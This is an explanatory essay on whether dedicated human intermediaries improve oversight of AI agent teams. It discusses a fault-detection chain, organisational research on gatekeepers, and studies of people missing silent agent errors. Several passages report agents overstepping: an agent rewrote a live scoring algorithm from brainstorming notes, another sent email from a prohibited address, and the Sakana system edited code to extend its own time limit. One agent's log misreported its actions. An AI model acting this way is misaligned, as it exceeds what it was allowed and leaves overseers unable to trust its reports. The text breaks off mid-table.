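# Dedicated human intermediaries in the oversight of AI agent teams

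## What a human intermediary does and how to judge one

A dedicated human intermediary is a person whose job is to watch a team of AI agents, interpret its work for the people who answer for the results, and carry their instructions back to the team. Some companies have created such posts, under various titles, as they moved agents from trials into daily business. Srinivasan and Wei (2026), in *To Thrive in the AI Era, Companies Need Agent Managers*, call the holder an "agent manager" and liken the job to that of a product manager in a software firm. SaaStr, which runs conferences and media for software founders, has a Chief AI Officer who does much the same work. The post is worth having if more faults get corrected with it than without it. This isn't certain, because the post also adds another person through whom information has to pass.

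### Agents, teams and principals

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal, plans steps towards it and carries them out with software tools. Most current agents are built around a large language model. Unlike a chatbot that returns a single answer, an agent works in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes an agent that plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again.

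The loop leaves the agent considerable freedom in how it reaches the goal, and faults in its method can go unnoticed. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, call the difference between what a person asked for and what the agent did the "goal-plan-execution gap". They watched a computational biology laboratory test agents on routine analyses. One agent had to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the figures fell within the laboratory's tolerance, and anyone who checked only the answer would have accepted it.

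An agent team is several agents that divide a task and pass messages or work to one another. Teams give an overseer more to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five specialised agents answered one trivia question, short enough to write in two lines, about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

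The principal is the person or body, such as a head of sales or a hospital board, that the agents work for and that answers for the result. Writing on oversight often assumes that the principal does the overseeing. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account, covers only a single principal who supervises agents, and leaves for further work the cases in which the principal is an institution or several people share the oversight. Many intermediaries will work in those cases, since an institution needs a person to read the logs on its behalf.

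### A working day over twenty agents

At SaaStr, three people work with more than 20 agents, whose work includes selling sponsorships, looking after sponsors, running the newsletter and sending invoices. Amelia Lerutte, the Chief AI Officer, manages the agents, and the founder, Jason Lemkin, is in the position of principal. SaaStr's *The Agents, Episode 12, with Jason Lemkin and Amelia Lerutte* describes one of Lerutte's Tuesdays.

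It lasted eight hours. About one hour went on checking the revenue figures, the three ideas that an agent puts forward each day, the performance of the email campaigns, the queue of unpaid invoices, and whether the automated processes were still running. The other seven hours began when Lerutte asked an agent to connect a few web forms to the new marketing system, because they still sent their data to the old one. The agent also criticised the page containing one of the forms and proposed rebuilding it. Next came a proposal to turn a 60-page sponsorship brochure into a live page, customised for each prospective sponsor, with an email to the sales staff showing which parts the prospect had read. Each proposal was sensible enough and needed a person's decision.

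Lerutte also reviews the quality of the agents' conversations with customers, corrects bad outputs and updates the information the agents draw on. A person at the company presses the button to send out each advertisement or newsletter segment. SaaStr requires staff to ask an agent what it plans to do before it starts sensitive work. When an agent took over contracts and invoices, a person supervised the first three deals.

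The company's own figures are inconsistent about how much of this work is oversight. In an advice column, SaaStr put agent management at 30% of Lerutte's time and told readers to budget 30 to 60 minutes a day for every two or three agents, which for 20 agents comes to between a little over three hours and ten hours. If only the round of checks counts, 20 agents got about three minutes each that Tuesday. Overseeing agents and building things with them are probably mixed together in practice, with building taking up the rest of the day. SaaStr adds that its staff work with only about six of the agents every day.

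Several faults went unnoticed at first. One agent stopped taking in new data but kept producing normal-looking output, until the results seemed slightly off and somebody investigated. Another time, a model read Lemkin's loose brainstorming notes and rewrote a live product's scoring algorithm to match. Lemkin found out only because a message mentioning the notes flashed up on a screen. These are anecdotes from a company with an interest in presenting itself as a success, though its admissions are easier to believe than its sales figures. The company is also not a pure case of an intermediary at work, because Lemkin spends eight hours a day with the agents too.

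### Neighbouring roles

An intermediary is most easily confused with the user who approves an agent's requests. Many agents ask the person who set the task for permission before taking a consequential step. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that this makes one person both user and overseer. That person wants the job finished and, after enough prompts, stops reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. In an example from SaaStr, staff in the back of a car, five minutes before going on stage, asked an agent to email more than 1,000 founders and investors about a brunch. The agent asked for approval and then sent the message from an address that the company's standing rules prohibit. An intermediary would not have been responsible for filling the brunch and might have had time to check the sender's address.

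An engineer who builds agents changes their instructions, tools and underlying model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone can stop or correct a single output, from systemic oversight, in which developers study behaviour over many tasks and redesign the system. The intermediary does mainly the first and the engineer mainly the second. The two roles overlap at small firms. TechChannel's *Managing AI Agents* reports that the manager of an agent is often also its creator, who then has to grade their own work. The roles also overlap before an agent runs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study of software developers, found that oversight starts at this stage, when developers set limits on the agent, revise its plan or supply part of the solution. An intermediary who carries instructions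 to the team also does some of this, within the limits the engineer has built.

An outside auditor works from records, usually after the event, and reports to a board, a regulator or the public. Auditors do not direct the agents, and much of the value of their judgement comes from that independence. The intermediary is present every day but lacks that independence.

Because one person can hold two of these positions at once, Gaube and colleagues treat them as roles. Under their definition of oversight, an organisation must deliberately assign it to people with the training and standing to do it. An intermediary is distinguished by being assigned to watch the agents as a job, while someone else is the principal. Organisational researchers have an older name for the linking part of this work, boundary spanning, which means connecting a group to people outside it by gathering, translating and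 passing on information.

### Three ways to arrange oversight

An organisation can oversee an agent team in broadly three ways. The first is direct oversight, in which the principal or the people who use the agents' work check it themselves. In the second, a dedicated human intermediary checks the work and reports to the principal. In the third, monitoring software checks the work, and a person hears only about what the software flags.

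Monitoring software includes ordinary tests, rules that block certain actions, alerts, and other agents. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026), which describes practice at the company that develops the Claude models, recommends having one agent do a task and another check the work. Some people there also keep an agent solely to decide which messages reach the humans on the team, and in what batches. A human intermediary spends a good part of the day on the same job, so the second and third arrangements compete more directly than they first appear to.

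Most organisations will mix the three and have to decide which should get additional time or staff. The phrase "human in the loop" is too broad to help with that decision. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research, lists the positions it can cover, from setting the goal and approving the plan to inspecting the finished product and investigating an incident. People in these positions see different information and have different amounts of time. The review recommends measuring what the oversight achieves, including detection, the quality of interventions, time and mental load, and giving no credit for simply having an approval button.

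### The detection chain

A fault in an agent's work gets corrected only if it passes four steps. Somebody has to examine the faulty action, recognise that it is wrong, and report it to a person with the power to change it, and that person has to act. Multiplying the four rates gives the share of all faults that the oversight corrects:

share corrected = share examined × share recognised × share reported × share acted on

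Each share is a proportion of the faults that passed the previous step. "Share recognised" is therefore the proportion of examined faults that the examiner recognises as faults. "Share examined" is the proportion of faults examined, which equals the proportion of actions examined only if the overseer picks actions at random. An overseer who is good at judging which actions are likely to be faulty will examine a larger share of the faults than of the actions.

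The steps resemble Gaube and colleagues' preconditions for oversight: the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it, interpret it correctly, and then have both the ability and a workable way to intervene. Their list has no separate entry for reporting. An intermediary adds this step, since a principal who checks the work in person has nobody to report to.

Examination fails mainly through overload, when more needs attention than the overseer can examine in time. A single trivia answer had 7,230 words behind it, so overload probably comes soon.

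There is some direct evidence on recognition, and it is discouraging. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent sometimes delivered correct code, sometimes code that passed the automatic checks despite a defect, and sometimes code that visibly failed them. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the defects that had passed the checks, and stayed confident when they did. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some misread evidence they already had.

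Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, saw something similar with an agent that operates a web browser. Twelve employees of a technology firm used it for three everyday tasks, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts produced a wrong result. One participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a shopping basket, though the browser showed two. In a later study, 12 participants found errors faster with a redesigned display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

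Both experiments are small and tested people with a single agent and a short task, which is closer to direct oversight than to an intermediary's job. Someone who reads agents' work all day may learn where silent faults occur, but may also know less than the user about what the user wanted. Neither experiment measures which effect is larger.

Reporting can fail through filtering or capture. Filtering is the selection, summary and rewording of information as it passes through an intermediary, and a summary can unintentionally omit a fault. Capture occurs when an overseer gradually comes to serve the interests of those overseen, or of those who profit from them, which gives the intermediary a motive to leave a fault out. The last step depends on the principal's attention and on clear authority. Passi and Singh warn that appointing a responsible person is not enough. The organisation also has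 to specify who may halt a process, withdraw an agent's credentials, demand a rerun or contest a result before anyone relies on it.

### A worked example

Nobody has measured all four shares for a real agent team. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the people writing technical standards lack validated measures of human oversight when several agents work together. The numbers in this example are therefore invented and only illustrate how the chain behaves.

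Suppose a team of 20 agents takes 400 actions a day that are worth checking, and 4 of them are seriously wrong. A principal working alone has other duties and checks a random 10% of these actions. The principal knows the business well, so they recognise 80% of the faults in that sample, and they correct every fault they recognise. They therefore correct 8% of all faults, or about one every three days.

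Now an intermediary takes over the checking. Working on it all day, the intermediary examines 50% of the actions, but knows the business less well than the principal and recognises only 60% of the faults in them. Some findings are lost or softened in reporting, so 80% reach the principal in recognisable form, and the principal acts on 75% of those. Of the 4 faults a day, the intermediary examines 2, recognises 1.2 and successfully reports 0.96, and 0.72 are corrected. This is 18% of the faults, more than twice the share the principal caught and corrected alone.

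| Step (all figures invented) | Principal alone | Intermediary | Intermediary does worse than the principal alone if this share falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined | 10% | 50% | 22% |
| Recognised | 80% | 60% | 27% |
| Reported | 100% | 80% | 36% |
| Acted on | 100% | 75% | 33% |
| **Corrected** | **8%** | **18%** | |

The last column shows how low each share can fall, with the other three held fixed, before the advantage is gone. For the share examined, the other three multiply to 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.36, and 0.08 ÷ 0.36 is about 22%. Each share can fall by more than half on its own, but smaller falls in several shares can also remove the advantage, because the shares multiply. An intermediary who examines 30%, recognises 50% and reports 70%, to a principal who acts on 70%, corrects a little over 7%. This is less than the 8% corrected without an intermediary, even though every share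 is still above its threshold.

The comparison also depends on how little the principal was doing before. A principal who found time for 90 actions a day instead of 40 would correct 18% without help. The case for an intermediary therefore rests partly on how valuable the principal's time is elsewhere.

The calculation so far assumes that the principal stops checking once the intermediary starts. If the principal keeps checking, and the two checks are independent, a fault survives only when both miss it. The chance of that is 0.92 × 0.82, or about 75%, so together they correct about 25% of faults. Under this assumption even a poor intermediary adds something. The role lowers detection only when the principal, the users or the engineers check less because somebody else has the job, which may well happen. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated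 overseers, they identified a risk of diffused responsibility, in which each person leaves the problem to the other.

The model leaves out a good deal, including false alarms. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a problem of picking signals out of noise, where false alarms matter as much as misses. Of the 200 actions the intermediary examines each day, 198 are sound. If the intermediary wrongly suspects 5% of those (another invented figure) and reports them at the same rate as real faults, the principal receives about eight mistaken reports for each correct one, and may then act on fewer than three-quarters of the reports.

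The model also leaves out the intermediary's salary and the hours the principal spends on reports, and it treats every serious fault as equally bad. It doesn't account for the time a report takes to arrive, either. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that if an agent has already done something irreversible before it asks, the person is only being notified and has no control over the outcome.

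The assumption of independence is probably the weakest. The principal and the intermediary may read the same logs and trust the same tests, which would tend to make them miss the same faults. Together they correct 26% if they never catch the same fault, but only 18% if the principal catches only faults that the intermediary would have caught anyway, in which case the principal's checking adds nothing. An organisation can estimate how much the two overlap by planting known faults in the agents' work and recording who notices which.

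## The case for a dedicated intermediary

In the 1960s and 1970s, organisational researchers argued for placing a person between groups of scientists, engineers and salespeople who worked for the same firm but had trouble understanding one another. By the same argument, an intermediary who knows both how a team of AI agents works and what the principal meant should improve two steps of the detection chain, by recognising more faults and by reporting them in terms the principal can act on.

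### Why groups stop understanding each other

People who work on the same problems for a long time develop a shorthand. Katz and Tushman (1979), in *External Communication and Project Performance*, trace it to a group's tasks, its members' shared experience, and its norms and history. Inside the group, the shorthand saves a lot of effort because a few words convey a lot of information and members seldom misunderstand each other. Suppose a sales office calls a customer "live" if they have bought something in the past 90 days and have no invoice in dispute. Everyone in the office knows this, but an outsider asked to count the live customers will take the word in its ordinary sense and get the wrong number.

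Katz and Tushman call the resulting difficulty "communication impedance". The more two groups differ in how they label and organise what they know, the more effort it takes them to communicate and the more often they misinterpret each other's messages. Misinterpretation is most likely when one side doesn't know the other's labels. The specialised language that helps a group do its work therefore also cuts it off from the outside information it needs to correct that work.

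An intermediary who is fluent in both the group's language and the language of outside sources can make outside information clear to the group. The intermediary gathers and understands the information, then restates it in words the group already uses. Training one person takes less effort than teaching everybody both languages, but the arrangement works only if that person is truly fluent in both.

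### Linking roles and their price

Not every firm needs someone in this position. Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch (1967), in *Organization and Environment*, compared ten firms that made plastics, packaged foods or containers. In plastics, where the science and the market both changed quickly, the research, production and sales departments had come to differ in their goals, how far ahead they planned and how they dealt with colleagues. The better plastics firms kept these differences and still coordinated closely, with the help of "integrators" whose job was to link the departments. The container firms had a steadier market and could coordinate through the ordinary chain of command. Effective integrators had an outlook between those of the departments they linked, and colleagues listened to them more for their knowledge than their rank.

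Jay Galbraith's *Designing Complex Organizations* (1973) ranks such roles among other devices in order of increasing expense. Galbraith assumes that the more uncertain a task is, the more information people must exchange while doing it. The cheapest device is direct talk between the managers concerned. If that isn't enough, the firm can appoint a liaison, then set up a temporary task force or a standing team, then hire a full-time integrating manager, such as a product manager. The most expensive is the matrix, in which staff answer to two bosses. Firms can also buy better information systems, or reorganise so that units have less to tell each other.

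Galbraith's scheme covers all three ways of overseeing an agent team. Direct oversight is direct contact, and monitoring software is an information system. A part-time intermediary is a liaison, while the full-time agent manager that Srinivasan and Wei propose is several levels higher. Galbraith's reasoning implies that a firm should pay for the more expensive role only after finding that direct contact fails.

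Howard Aldrich and Diane Herker (1977), in *Boundary Spanning Roles and Organization Structure*, describe two functions of people whose jobs link an organisation to outsiders. They process information, selecting what the organisation needs and so protecting their colleagues from overload, and they represent the organisation to outsiders. An intermediary over an agent team processes information when deciding which of the day's 400 actions the principal should hear about, and represents the principal when turning the principal's wishes into instructions. Explaining the agents' work to the principal can easily become defending it. The sociologist Ronald Burt's later work on brokers, who benefit from being the only link between two groups, gives a further reason to ask whose interests the intermediary serves.

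An intermediary needs strong ties inside the business as well as outside contacts. Michael Tushman and Thomas Scanlan (1981), in *Boundary Spanning Individuals*, found that information entered a group through people with strong ties on both sides, and that colleagues consulted those they considered technically competent. Katz and Tushman add, from earlier research, that people with many outside contacts and few inside ones are often isolated and perform poorly. An intermediary who understands the agents perfectly but whom nobody in the business consults would examine and recognise many faults, but fail to communicate them at the reporting step.

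### Gatekeepers in an industrial laboratory

In the 1960s, Thomas Allen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology observed that a few engineers in a laboratory kept up with outside developments and that their colleagues turned to them for news. He called these engineers gatekeepers. By 1979 there was still almost no direct evidence that projects with a gatekeeper did better than those without one.

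Katz and Tushman looked for that evidence in the research and development facility of a large American corporation. All 345 professional staff, who worked on 61 projects, took part. On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, each person listed everyone they had talked to about work and how often. The response rate was 93%. Katz and Tushman defined a gatekeeper as anyone in the top fifth of their department both for conversations with colleagues and for conversations outside the company. Twenty projects had a gatekeeper and 40 did not. Nine senior managers then rated the technical performance of the projects they knew on a seven-point scale, and each project received between four and five ratings on average.

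Across all projects, those with a gatekeeper scored 4.70 and those without one scored 4.53, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results changed when Katz and Tushman separated the projects into three types. Research projects produced general knowledge, such as the physics of glass. Development projects turned known ideas into new products, and technical service projects made existing products cheaper or better. The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to +1.

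| Type of project | Projects with / without a gatekeeper | Gatekeeper's presence and rating | Members' outside contacts and rating, with a gatekeeper | Members' outside contacts and rating, without a gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 5 / 9 | −0.47 | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| Development | 8 / 15 | +0.51 | +0.31 | −0.45 |
| Technical service | 7 / 16 | no significant link | +0.31 | −0.19 |

Development projects with gatekeepers had better ratings than those without, while research projects with gatekeepers had worse ones. Katz and Tushman had predicted this difference. Scientists in different organisations share methods and vocabulary, so a researcher can talk directly to a university colleague, and a go-between only gets in the way. Development engineers, however, define their problems in the firm's own terms. On development projects without a gatekeeper, more contact with outsiders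 was associated with lower ratings.

Gatekeepers seem to have done more than relay news, judging by the last two columns. On development projects that had one, more outside contact went with higher ratings, and the correlation rose to +0.55 when Katz and Tushman counted only the other members' conversations. They attribute this to gatekeepers coaching their colleagues, who then got more from talking to outsiders themselves.

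Ordinary supervisors did not have the same effect. Katz and Tushman's *The Influence of Gatekeepers on Project Performance in a Major R&D Facility* (1980) found, as the earlier paper had, that development projects whose supervisor was not a gatekeeper had lower ratings the more that supervisor talked to outsiders (a correlation of −0.51). This may mean that contact without fluency does harm, but it may also mean that supervisors of struggling projects seek outside help.

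Katz and Tushman (1981) returned to the laboratory about five years later for *An Investigation Into the Managerial Roles and Career Paths of Gatekeepers* and found that none of the 15 supervisors who had been gatekeepers was still doing that job. Eleven were in higher management, one had risen on a separate ladder for technical specialists, and three had left. A firm that builds its oversight of agents around one gifted intermediary should probably expect to lose that person within a few years.

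All three papers use the same data, so they don't confirm one another. The groups are also small, and the research result rests on only 14 projects. Its reported significance at the 5% level holds only for a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test gives a probability of about 9%. The managers who rated the projects also considered how well each one cooperated with other parts of the organisation, which could favour any project with a well-connected member. But that bias would also have raised the ratings of research projects with such a member, and those were rated lower than research projects without one.

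A bigger problem with applying the laboratory research to agent teams is that it showed gatekeepers bringing in useful ideas but did not count the faults they caught. Nobody had appointed these gatekeepers, either, and Katz and Tushman identified them by what they were already doing. Hospitals, where nurses act as intermediaries between patients and doctors, offer a closer test of catching faults.

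### Which agent teams resemble a development project

Agents have a great deal of public information but little about the firm that uses them. How much this matters depends on the task. If a team of agents surveys the published literature on a disease, any specialist can judge the result against common standards. This resembles a research project, so the specialist should probably deal with the agents directly. If the team writes to sponsors on the firm's behalf, the result is correct only if it follows the firm's own rules, such as which address the company may send from. The only fault in SaaStr's brunch invitation was that it broke a rule of this kind.

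Local work isn't enough to make gatekeepers useful, though, because technical service was also local and its gatekeepers made no measurable difference. Katz and Tushman suggest two reasons, both of which they thought of after seeing the results. The first is that the technology was mature and changed slowly, and the second is that senior managers understood it well enough to keep staff informed through normal channels. The first fits poorly with their finding that development projects with gatekeepers performed better whether staff described their work as stable or changing. The second looks more promising, because people on development projects knew things their managers did not.

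This suggests that an intermediary is most likely to help an agent team when both the quality of the work depends on the firm's own definitions and unwritten rules, and the principal doesn't know enough about how the work is done to judge it unaided. A founder who wrote the company newsletter for ten years can check an agent's draft without help. A hospital board that oversees agents scheduling operating theatres is more likely to need an intermediary, because it lacks detailed knowledge of the work and the schedule follows that hospital's own conventions. This inference extends findings from one laboratory in the 1970s to a different kind of worker, so it's best treated as a hypothesis.

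Every gatekeeper in the laboratory had worked on the same project for nearly two years or longer. Katz and Tushman doubt that management can order someone to take an interest in outside technology, but think it can place an interested person where colleagues will talk to them. By the same reasoning, a firm filling the post should look for an employee who already experiments with agents and has the trust of the business, and seat that person among the people who use the agents' work.

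Katz and Tushman also warn against making the role official. Engineers took their mistakes and half-formed questions to a gatekeeper because they didn't fear being judged, and a formal title could end that. The warning applies less to agents, which have no careers to protect, than to the people who use them. Staff who have quietly automated part of their job may not want to tell an official observer, who may then never learn that some of the agents exist.

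### Agent managers in post and on paper

Some companies already employ people to do this. Srinivasan and Wei describe Zach Stauber, a support agent manager at the customer relations software company Salesforce. He manages AI agents in support, sales and marketing, and starts and ends the day with dashboards, scorecards and monitoring tools. Lerutte at SaaStr is another example.

Stauber's routine differs from a gatekeeper's. The gatekeeping supervisors who later rose into management averaged about 74 work contacts a week inside the company and fewer than five outside it. Most of their linking work was talking to colleagues. If the same holds for agents, an intermediary who spends the day on dashboards spends too little time talking to colleagues, since the dashboards cover only the agents' side of the boundary.

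According to PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight*, which summarises the article by Srinivasan and Wei, an agent manager would set performance measures tied to business results, check outputs for accuracy and bias, audit decisions against company policy and oversee retraining when performance drifts. The central argument is that naming one person as responsible closes an "accountability gap". Otherwise, when an agent wrongly approves a refund, the developer, the business unit, the IT department and the risk managers can each assume that the error is someone else's responsibility.

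This argument applies to the last two steps of the chain, reporting and action. It doesn't depend on language, and it may be the stronger one for many firms. But a firm can close the gap without creating a new post by naming an owner in the business unit, so the argument is a better case for clear responsibility than for an intermediary.

Most of the people recommending the role have something to sell. Beam AI's *What Is an Agent Manager?* identifies Srinivasan as a Harvard Business School academic and Wei as an employee of Salesforce, which sells agents and tools for managing them. Beam AI, which also sells agents, reports that the customers who get the most value all have someone accountable for the agents. That is evidence for the role only if the disappointed customers lacked such a person. PYMNTS puts productivity gains in its headline but gives no measurement of any.

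Survey figures on the role mostly measure intentions. *Manager Who Had to Onboard a Nonemployee* (2026), a blog essay, quotes Microsoft's 2025 Work Trend Index, in which 28% of managers were considering hiring people to lead mixed teams of humans and agents, and 32% planned to hire agent specialists within 12 to 18 months. Elsewhere, existing staff act as intermediaries for part of the day. Salesforce describes contact-centre supervisors who track the performance of AI agents and step in when one mishandles a customer, while still coaching their human staff. In the laboratory, supervisors without a gatekeeper's contacts were poor substitutes for gatekeepers, which is some reason to doubt that adding the task to a supervisor's job is enough.

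PYMNTS describes the proposal's aim as supervising agents as if they were employees, and that comparison may do harm. *Your AI agent can be a teammate* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026) reports research by Emma Wiles of Boston University in which people caught 18% fewer errors when they believed the work came from an "AI employee" rather than a chatbot. In the invented example of the 20-agent team, a drop of that size would cut the share of faults recognised from 60% to about 49%, and the share corrected from 18% to just under 15%. Ferrazzi and Smith would keep the language of teammates and attach stricter standards to it. An organisation could more simply leave the comparison with employees out of the intermediary's job description.

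### What companies told Anthropic

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) looks more broadly at how firms are rearranging work, based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it. Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers kept the interviews anonymous and chose companies for variety, from trucking firms to hedge funds. The interviews can therefore show what kinds of problem occur, but not how common they are. Another limitation is that Anthropic was interviewing its own customers.

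Several of the problems look like communication impedance. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, describes the "Claude grenade", in which an enthusiastic user generates seven pages of instructions and drops them on the IT team, or has Claude email the whole company. A colleague can need more than ten minutes to work out what a message means when it took seconds to write. One exasperated recipient told the group chat they would read no more AI emails. At another company, the chief investment officer discovered that an AI-generated financial forecast rested on outdated assumptions.

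In both examples, whoever happened to receive the output had to translate it. An intermediary could have cut the seven pages to the two requests the IT team needed. The forecast example weakens the case for an intermediary, because a senior user with deep knowledge of the business caught the fault. An intermediary who knew the agents well and finance less well might have missed it.

Huxiu reports that because AI can now draft certain legal documents, junior lawyers at some firms review the drafts alongside senior lawyers to build the judgement they once gained by drafting. This is direct oversight by two people, and it trains them to recognise faults. Firms that want capable intermediaries in ten years will need some way to train them, and watching dashboards is unlikely to be enough.

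The interviews also support the worry about official observers. Huxiu reports on an executive whose staff would not say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs. Some supervisors were using AI-generated reports on workload and error rates to question employees about drops in efficiency. In a company like that, an intermediary who reports to management will hear less than one whom staff see as there to help them.

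### Whether fluent agents need a translator

The language argument looks weaker for agents than for engineers. A development engineer in the 1970s had to find an outside expert, reach them by telephone and follow their jargon. An agent writes clear English, leaves a log, and will restate its results more plainly for a principal who is an accountant or a nurse, at any hour and as often as asked. Each agent then does part of the translating that Katz and Tushman assigned to a person.

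Direct exchange also helps within the team. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, argue that much of what managers know about human teams applies to agents, including that people should get specifications from the experts who wrote them rather than from a division chief. They describe a research system at Anthropic in which agents save their results to shared files, so a coordinating agent doesn't have to read and relay everything. A principal who can open the same files also has less need of a human coordinator.

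However, an agent that writes fluent English may still use words differently from the firm. People who hear jargon can tell that they need an explanation. When an agent reports the number of "live customers" in a well-written sentence, they may not notice that the agent means something different by the term. The faulty fruit-fly analysis, for instance, produced a figure with the right label and a plausible value. Asking questions helps only people who suspect which question to ask. Logs can also be misleading, as the shopping-basket log was in the web-browsing study.

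The volume of work adds to the difficulty. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced, and many employees had started building tools to keep track of the agents. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a human. Anthropic is an extreme case because it both makes the agents and is one of their heaviest users, but other firms may be heading the same way.

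These figures show that users are short of attention, which is the usual reason for hiring an intermediary. But if one employee's agents produce half a week's reading, a full-time reader could cover only two employees. No firm will hire on that scale, and people in liaison roles already tend to have more demands on them than they can meet. An intermediary will therefore have to sample the agents' output, and is worth having only if they choose or judge the sample better than a busy user would.

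The case therefore depends on whether someone can learn where agents go wrong. A person who reads the work of 20 agents every day sees far more errors than a user who sees a few a month, and may notice that a certain agent guesses when a database is slow, or that totals are unreliable after a change of template. The gatekeepers had years to build up such knowledge. Schneier and Sanders expect AI systems to change much faster than human colleagues do, and an upgrade could make last month's list of typical errors useless. Users' more casual knowledge would also go out of date, and a full-time intermediary would at least relearn faster. The intermediary's knowledge of the firm's own language should last longer, which favours recruiting from inside the business over hiring a specialist in agents.

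The coaching that Katz and Tushman inferred from the laboratory may also be worth copying. Users already see the work and know best what they asked for. If an intermediary spent part of each week showing them the latest faults and how to spot them, they would recognise a larger share of faults and could correct many on the spot, without passing on a report or waiting for anyone.

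## The case for keeping oversight with users, builders and the organisation

An intermediary who coaches users leaves much of the checking to them. Some researchers would go further and build oversight mainly around the people who know the work, the companies that build the agents and the organisation that uses them. They argue that naming a responsible person does not by itself produce oversight. Passi and Singh make this argument most fully, based on fieldwork in the computational biology laboratory where an agent used one fruit fly to represent a whole group.

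### A graph that looked right

Passi and Singh set four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must know what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, and must be able to observe its intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its final answer. Control means setting limits in advance, such as which data the agent may open. Intervention means stopping, redirecting or undoing the work in time. It depends on the other three, since being able to pause an agent is little help to an overseer who can't tell when to do so. Yet in the agents they have observed, builders concentrate on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

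Limits set in advance don't always hold. In 2024 Sakana AI tested a system meant to carry out research from start to finish, with a time limit on its experiments. When an experiment ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have shortened the experiment.

One of the laboratory's tasks illustrates how demanding knowledge and observation can be. An agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (on the ground) or "swing" (moving through the air). Tracking software had already recorded the position of each leg tip in every frame of video. The agent had to convert these positions into speeds, smooth them because the raw speeds are jagged, and count anything slower than 20 millimetres per second as stance. It then had to keep only the periods when the fly was walking, which a second file listed frame by frame, because the labels don't mean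 anything when a fly is moving its legs to groom.

Ryo, the lead researcher, had a quick way to check such an analysis. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if he plotted the two front legs, one line should rise as the other fell. If the lines didn't alternate, an earlier step had gone wrong.

However, this check misses a fault that Ryo also described. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. If an agent moves data between the two without allowing for this, every label shifts by one frame. The code still runs without an error message, the lines still alternate and the graph looks right.

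A programmer with no biology wouldn't know that the legs should alternate or that grooming has to be removed, and a biologist who had never used both languages might not suspect the numbering. An intermediary who looks after agents in several departments is unlikely to have both kinds of knowledge for each one. This is probably the best argument for leaving judgements about method to people in the field.

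The laboratory study is weaker evidence for leaving oversight to ordinary users. The team's job was to test agents, so it designed the tasks, ran the agents under fixed conditions, and had the time, which most users lack, to examine the records afterwards. In that respect it resembled a group of dedicated overseers who were also experts in the subject.

The team also disagreed about how much of the method to put in an agent's instructions. Brief instructions exposed the agent's wrong assumptions because it had to choose a method itself, but detailed ones risked doing the scientific part of the task for it. In one small trial, detailed instructions improved the agent's results slightly but made it more expensive to run. An intermediary who passes on a scientist's request has to make the same choice while knowing less about which details matter.

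### What Passi and Singh recommend

Passi and Singh object to organisations that assign an oversight role and do nothing more, not to assigned roles themselves. They think an organisation that requires oversight should also provide dedicated time, training and staff for it, and count it as part of the job rather than adding it to a full workload. Where the stakes are high, the organisation should also work out what expertise a person needs to judge whether the agents' methods are acceptable.

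Passi and Singh want builders to share responsibility for oversight with deployers, the organisations that decide where and how agents enter their work. A deployer's users need clear controls and a way to contest results, its teams need review routines and somewhere to take problems, and the organisation as a whole needs audits and records. Passi and Singh also advise deployers to secure access to incident logs and a right to independent assessment before they adopt a system, since a vendor may be less helpful after something has gone wrong. Builders should let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They should also adjust the detail to the reader, because an expert on a risky task may need the full record of actions, while a novice may do better with alerts and a summary.

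These recommendations are plausible, but Passi and Singh did not test whether organisations that follow them catch more faults. Deployers also can't carry out some of them on their own. A small firm, for example, can't make the builder of its agents redesign the display, but it can give an employee two days a week to read the logs. Passi and Singh would presumably accept such an intermediary, provided the employee had the training and authority they ask for.

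### What users count as a failure

The knowledge an overseer needs depends on the kind of fault. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect or want, and left out complaints that it simply wasn't capable enough. A language model sorted the posts and found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 of them, which the researchers divided into 23 types in seven groups.

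| Group of failures | Share of the 6,623 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running long after it has stopped making progress |
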